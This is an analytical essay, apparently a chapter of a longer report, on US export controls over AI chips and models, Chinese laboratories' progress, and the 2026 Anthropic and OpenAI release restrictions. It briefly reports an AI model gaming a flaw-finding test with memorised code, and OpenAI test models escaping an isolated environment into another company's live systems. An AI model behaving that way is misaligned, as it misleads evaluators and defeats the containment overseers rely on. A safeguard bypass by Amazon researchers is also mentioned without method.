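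New mines and refineries take years to build, so production figures do not yet reflect the full response to the 2025 controls. To try to prevent another bankruptcy like Molycorp's, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now runs the same mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

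## 2022–2026: chip controls and the progress of Chinese AI

The United States restricted China's access to chips and chipmaking machines mainly to limit the AI it could build. Four years after the first rules that applied to all of China, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model on public release. Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite the controls, though the controls may have kept them from reaching it.

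### What a shortage of chips affects first

An AI laboratory needs computing power to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Post-training then improves its performance on particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make good answers more likely. Experiments are smaller training runs that help researchers choose which designs and data to use at full scale. Serving users takes computing power for every word the model generates.

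A chip shortage doesn't necessarily harm the model a laboratory is training now, because managers can give that work priority. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 4,000 to train its next model. If it loses half its chips, it can still train the same model on 4,000, but it has only 1,000 left for experiments and users instead of 6,000. The new model's benchmark scores will not fall, but its users will wait longer for answers, and later models will be worse because the laboratory ran fewer experiments.

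Chinese developers have described difficulty running their models for customers. After the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, it admitted in a public post that the service was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that another developer, DeepSeek, delayed a model to avoid similar problems. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

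Publishing a model's weights partly gets around the chip shortage, because companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can then run the model for its users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But a developer may earn little when another company runs its model, and it sees less of how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users.

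### How DeepSeek trained with less

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in less than two months. Like the A800, the H800 had slower links between chips so that Nvidia could sell it in China. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour.

One saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in groups called experts, and for each token (a word or part of a word) a small router picks a few experts to do the work. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations needed for training:

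C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If every token had used all the parameters, C would have been 18 times as large, although a smaller model that used all its parameters for every token might have performed as well as V3.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which lets a chip work up to twice as fast. Short numbers cause rounding errors, so its engineers scaled them in small blocks and added up the results more precisely. The H800's slow links were also a problem, because the experts sit on different chips that must constantly exchange data. The engineers programmed the chips to calculate and send data at the same time, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They also compressed the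 model's record of the earlier words in a conversation to save memory when serving users.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. During reinforcement learning the model gave a group of answers to each problem, and each answer received a score relative to the group:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

Here r is the reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in four is correct, it scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training favours the reasoning behind the correct one. Because this method compares answers within the group, it doesn't need the second large model that a common alternative uses to estimate how well the first is doing.

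The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek noted that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The controls also had little to do with most of these methods. Google researchers described a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and any laboratory saves money by doing fewer calculations. The work on slow links is the clearest response to American policy.

### Stockpiled, smuggled, rented and home-made chips

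DeepSeek's parent fund had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rules. Other buyers turned to smugglers. Mint reports that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China in a few months of 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be about 25,000 chips, enough for several training runs the size of DeepSeek's V3 but far fewer than American companies buy. Restricted B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, have also turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

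Chinese companies found it easier to rent advanced AI chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. This seemed lawful because an October 2023 rule, which barred exports of chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, did not say whether that included renting (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), but it remained unclear whether ordinary commercial renting was legal.

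Some laboratories have also moved to Chinese chips. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* states that the Beijing developer Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. But Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said in late 2026 that China's chip industry still struggled to provide enough capacity for training (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. One finished model does not show that Huawei's chips are plentiful or reliable enough to train the next, larger one. Zhipu apparently still needs foreign computing power, since a person familiar with its plans expects the latest American limits to delay its next flagship.

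### Training on American models' answers

Laboratories can also save computing power through distillation, in which they send many questions to a stronger model and train their own model to reproduce its answers. They then need less trial and error, because the stronger model's developer has already done that work.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits a new design. Anthropic competes with these companies, but according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters reached a similar conclusion about Chinese developers in general after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company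 documents and job advertisements.

That review does not show how much the Chinese models gained from distillation, but there is better evidence from after American companies began blocking it. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the new safeguards slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot, and Moonshot started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is right, access to American models had been making up for part of the chip shortage, and the small gap between the two countries' models understates the effect the controls would have on their own.

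### How far behind?

The most recent estimate is from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index of AI progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better Chinese open-weight model had appeared.

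The gap is wider on cyber capability. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The other estimates below cover open-weight models in general, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

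| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026, best Chinese model | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026, best American open-weight model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

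Raschka dates closed models from their public release, so he leaves out stronger models that American laboratories keep for themselves. His measure also shows only when an American model first matched Kimi's present score, not how long Moonshot will need to match the present American leader. The gap looks large on a different index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

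The cyber estimate covers only one skill, and the gap in that skill has changed quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Scores can also overstate ability. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model had used code memorised from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). American models do this too, so the gap may be less affected than the scores.

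Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models more generally, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. On Raschka's measure, however, R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, so it is unclear whether China has been catching up since R1.

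These figures don't measure the effect of the controls. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is further behind than Kimi, although Amazon can buy any chip it can afford. A lag of several months can evidently arise without export controls, but a country with plenty of chips might have no lag.

### Did scarcity help Chinese laboratories?

Some people argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's work on slow links and the small gap in scores support this argument. According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models, finds it surprising that closed laboratories' greater computing power did not widen their lead in late 2025 and early 2026. But he also thinks that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

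Efficiency gains have to be very large to make up for lost chips. If scarcity doubles a laboratory's efficiency but leaves it with a fifth of the chips, it can do only 40 per cent as much as it could have without the shortage. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to a much larger supply of chips.

DeepSeek's own statements do not support the idea that scarcity helped. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. This admission is stronger evidence than Liang's complaint, because developers who want more chips have a reason to complain, while a company has little reason to advertise a weakness in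 its own product. The controls probably hurt Chinese laboratories more than the extra efficiency helped them, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad on a large scale. It requires a licence when the chips' combined processing score exceeds 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. With that many chips, DeepSeek would have needed five months instead of two to train V3.

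According to National Law Review, data centres that share work count together towards the limit, and the rule also applies to chips installed before it took effect. The rule seems to let a company rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would help more with experiments and serving users than with a large training run. Chinese companies can still rent more than the limit for commercial systems that recommend products or videos, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

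The department's legal position is open to challenge. It now says its 2023 rule had already banned such renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it more power. Some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case.

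Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. The person said that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

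This is an internal forecast from an unnamed source, and it describes a complete cutoff that may not happen. It is still more direct evidence than benchmark scores, because it concerns one company's expected loss of a specific input. The forecast also helps explain why earlier controls had so little effect on Moonshot's release dates, since the company had been training on American chips all along.

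Chinese models may now fall further behind, but American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a wider gap alone would not show that the rule had worked. Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be more informative. Triolo thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other developers. If their progress slows much more than that of DeepSeek, which has been moving to Huawei chips, the rule is a likely cause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the gap to widen at first but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

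### How much can a limit on chips bind?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures suggesting that frontier models need less computing power than many outsiders thought. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. About 32,000 of them could therefore complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, while the 760 that the remote-access rule allows would need more than ten years. Yet 32,000 H100s have less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production. If China concentrated its chips in one laboratory and could make them work together reliably, it could complete a training run of this size without foreign help.

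Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI ability to better methods rather than more computing power. His figures for OpenAI's models show how much of that growth came after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The capability score combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
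| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3, which gained more from reinforcement learning. So a laboratory that cannot carry out the largest pretraining run can still do well by improving later training, as DeepSeek did with R1. But reinforcement learning also needs computing power, because the model must produce many answers.

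Better methods also shorten the delay that a given shortage causes. If improvements halve the computing power needed for a given result every h months, a laboratory with 1/R of its rival's computing power will reach that result later by:

Delay = h × log₂ R

A laboratory with a quarter of the leader's computing power is a year behind if h is six months, but only six months behind if h is three months. The formula assumes that both laboratories learn of each improvement at once. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the follower has to find them through its own experiments, which a shortage of chips makes harder. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

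Pretraining may also be regaining importance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They have improved greatly since. Chinese laboratories made much of their progress between those two releases, when a shortage of chips for large pretraining runs mattered least.

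## 2025–2026: restrictions on AI models and AI research

Chip controls limit what foreign laboratories can train, but foreigners may not need to train a model if they can copy or use an American one, so the United States has also tried to control the models. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the models trained with the most computing power, but the next administration dropped the rule before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. By December the National Security Agency had reportedly asked companies to hold back some of their research, and China had also drafted controls.

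### The January 2025 rule on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help. In its last days in office, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models to the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the control on the grounds that such models might help people without specialist training make weapons of mass destruction, and might support cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

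The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and the department extended it to some weights produced abroad. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The same rule limited how many advanced chips each country could receive.

Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the Commerce Department exempted open-weight models, which the public can freely download. The exemption was realistic because licensing can't stop the spread of a file that anyone can copy, as happened with the encryption program PGP in the 1990s. But it also let developers avoid the control by publishing their models' weights.

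Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the burdensome requirements would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

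In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Many accounts nonetheless treat the rule as gone. The department had sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

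Nobody had to obey the rule, so it provides little evidence about effects on research. Its threshold, however, has become outdated. By Jared Kaplan's figures, it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. The old limits on computer exports covered more machines as processors got faster, whereas a fixed limit on training computation covers fewer of the capable models as methods improve.

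### June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of powerful new models, lasting up to 30 days. He had refused to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI chief David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reported that officials had 60 days to design tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the President expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening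 lines.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

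The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable. Semafor adds that American officials had worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, a concern that reportedly referred to a South Korean telecoms company. The department lifted both controls on 30 June.

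| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public worldwide | Selected security partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American institutions |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved American institutions, with other partners to follow |

In return, Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also commits the company to giving government evaluators earlier access to models and safeguards, quickly telling officials about serious failures, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint work. Four weeks earlier, the President had asked companies to do many of these things voluntarily.

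### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and that the government learned of it. The researchers worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the discovery was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as Sacks presented it. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In this account, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government used export law reluctantly, as a last resort. Sacks also wrote that the administration hoped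 the problem would be fixed quickly and Fable would return to general release (InfoQ, 2026).

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable when tested on the same material. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could do that too. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

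Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence on either side, but Anthropic was testing its own product. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in a product it helps fund.

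On 26 June, officials asked OpenAI to limit a release as well, so their concern evidently went beyond Anthropic, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly. Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against the company. The Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. On 15 June, before the request to OpenAI, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable cyber abilities.

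Whether the order could have worked also depends on which of the two accounts is right. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, foreign users could have found them with Kimi K2.7, so the order withheld almost nothing from those users. If officials feared that someone would eventually unlock the model's full abilities, there was much more to protect. British and American government testers later tried Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model released in July, on 41 recent flaws in a browser engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

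Anthropic and the government disagreed more about the facts than about the principle. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a transparent procedure based on technical evidence. Lutnick's letter was not the result of such a procedure.

### Is an answer an export?

The department cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither power settles whether using a model counts as exporting it, or obviously justifies a ban on Canadians.

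When someone abroad sends a question to Fable, Anthropic runs the model on its servers and sends back an answer. The weights never leave those servers. For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to that person. So the department's case depends on what, if anything, Anthropic releases by answering.

Handing over the weights would be the clearest case, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would therefore affect only employees with direct access. Rozenshtein warns that it might bar some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

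Another possibility is that the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might fit that definition. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter named the models, not their answers, and never identified which controlled items the answers might help produce. The theory would also better justify a narrower order, because most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with weapons.

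In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. It had already said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies rely on these opinions, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that House members thought the agency lacked it. The bill was still pending in June.

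The department's best reply is that access may transfer part of the technology, even without the weights, by making distillation possible. Harvard Law Review compares this with machine-readable object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good in law but weaker in practice, since distillation presumably works if Chinese developers are using it on Anthropic's models, as Anthropic suspects.

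Harvard Law Review also considers whether sanctions law could support the order. Sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the government from using the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Export law has a similar exception for software that its maker has widely distributed. The essay finds no single law that squarely supports what the department did.

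Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable and sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case before the court settled the question, once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had also ended without a final ruling, after the government changed course. The department can therefore send another such letter, and its recipient will face the same uncertainty. The November 2026 rule on renting chips raises a related doubt because it also treats a remote service as something the department can license.

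### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the models in advance, was limiting the launch at their request, and expected to release the models generally within weeks.

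The arrangement may have been stricter than that. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the models.

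OpenAI called the step voluntary, and it received no export order. But when it agreed, a government order was keeping a competitor's best public model offline, so OpenAI had a good idea of what could happen if it refused. In the same announcement, it objected to the practice and warned that a permanent system of this kind would keep the best tools from developers, security teams and foreign partners.

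Limiting who may use a released model does not control how its developer handles it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models with reduced safeguards had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that policymakers focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on containment. The June measures would not have prevented the incident, because no customer was involved.

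### What the shutdown changed

The best-documented effects are on Anthropic's own products. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that in more than 99 per cent of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. The episode still caused customers a small inconvenience after Fable came back, because the classifier also stops harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. An older model answers those requests instead.

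The dispute also shifted some research towards safeguards. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging a bypass. The draft covers how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed in June, the company and the government would at least have had common criteria for discussing the bypass.

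The evidence for wider effects is much weaker. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities "were stunted by the loss". CEPA argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. Both claims are plausible, but they are judgements rather than measurements, made within days or weeks of the event.

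The immediate harm to customers was probably limited. Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, although Legion said it had. Customers could return to Anthropic's older models or use GPT-5.5. Firms still testing Fable lost 18 days, while any that had rebuilt a product around it in those three days would have lost a good deal of work.

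The loss of Mythos could have been more serious for security teams. InfoQ reported that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Two weeks without the newest version might have left some dangerous flaws undiscovered for longer. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI is already finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A two-week break in discovery would have made little difference to a team with a long backlog, though it might have mattered a lot to a team about to check a vital system.

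The use of Chinese models is even harder to connect with the order. Their share of business use on OpenRouter rose over about 18 months, so the rise is almost no evidence of the effect of an 18-day shutdown. A useful study would compare customers who had adopted Fable with similar customers who had stayed on an older Claude model, and check whether the first group later moved more of its work to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic and the services that resell its models would have the necessary records.

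Predictions about foreign purchasing are more about trust than lost days of work. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski go further, treating access to American models as a privilege that a country can lose within days, whatever its alliances. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response to one. Foreign buyers may not care much about the motive, since a hospital that lost its software would be without it whether or not anyone meant to harm the hospital.

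Even buyers who want independence have few ways to get it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of frontier computing power is under American or Chinese control, and the cost of training the leading models has been growing two- to threefold or more each year. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and run open-weight models on their own computers. Running open-weight models is the form of induced substitution most likely to appear soon, because it needs no new laboratory. The best of these models are mostly Chinese, so a country that used them would often exchange dependence on one foreign government for some dependence on another, although no one can switch off a model the country has already downloaded.

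### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these unpublished discoveries concerned cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). American officials urged a faster move to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

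The companies responded publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Restricting access meets part of the NSA's reported request, but the companies did not announce a pause, and their statement leaves them free to continue the research.

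The NSA seems to be relying on persuasion, as it did when it set up its voluntary review of academic papers in 1981. This time it is dealing with two companies instead of a scattered group of professors, which makes an agreement easier to reach and monitor. The companies also have more reason to cooperate than the professors did, because they have just seen what an export order can do. But a small team coordinating with the agency would give it early knowledge of weaknesses in the ciphers of governments whose messages it wants to read. Outsiders cannot tell how much that interest, rather than public safety, motivates the request.

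In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes the case against slowing down. She favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can assume discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause also delays the researchers who would design replacements.

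The strength of this argument depends on how quickly others catch up. If open-weight models catch up at breaking ciphers as quickly as they have at other cyber skills, a pause might keep a new kind of attack out of general reach for about half a year, or longer if the companies found it with models they have not released. Half a year is enough time to fix software but not to replace encryption built into equipment around the world. A pause would therefore help most if defenders used the time to begin replacing the vulnerable systems, which requires telling at least some defenders what is wrong.

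### Chinese controls and American bills

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American lawyers had argued for almost exactly this distinction, and under the Chinese draft Fable's customers would not have been receiving an export.

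The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

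Its effect will depend largely on how officials apply the simplified procedure. If they approve new open-weight releases routinely, foreign users will notice little. If they begin to hold back the strongest models, countries that turned to Chinese weights to escape American controls will depend on Beijing's approval for new versions, although they can keep using the old ones. Woodward and Rogoyski had already warned that relying on open-weight models carried more political risk than people commonly assume.

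By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
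|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only Schiff's bill would make approval a routine condition of release. This would replace June's improvised arrangements with a known procedure, but every advanced model would have to wait for a decision, even if nobody had concerns about it. The delay could be trivial or serious, depending on how soon regulators must decide and what evidence they require. A power to block releases, which all the proposals include, would delay most developers less than routine approval but leave them less certain whether they could release a model.

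Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. A developer working at Moonshot's usual pace could release three generations of models in that time.

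## 2018–2026: the argument over which precedents fit AI

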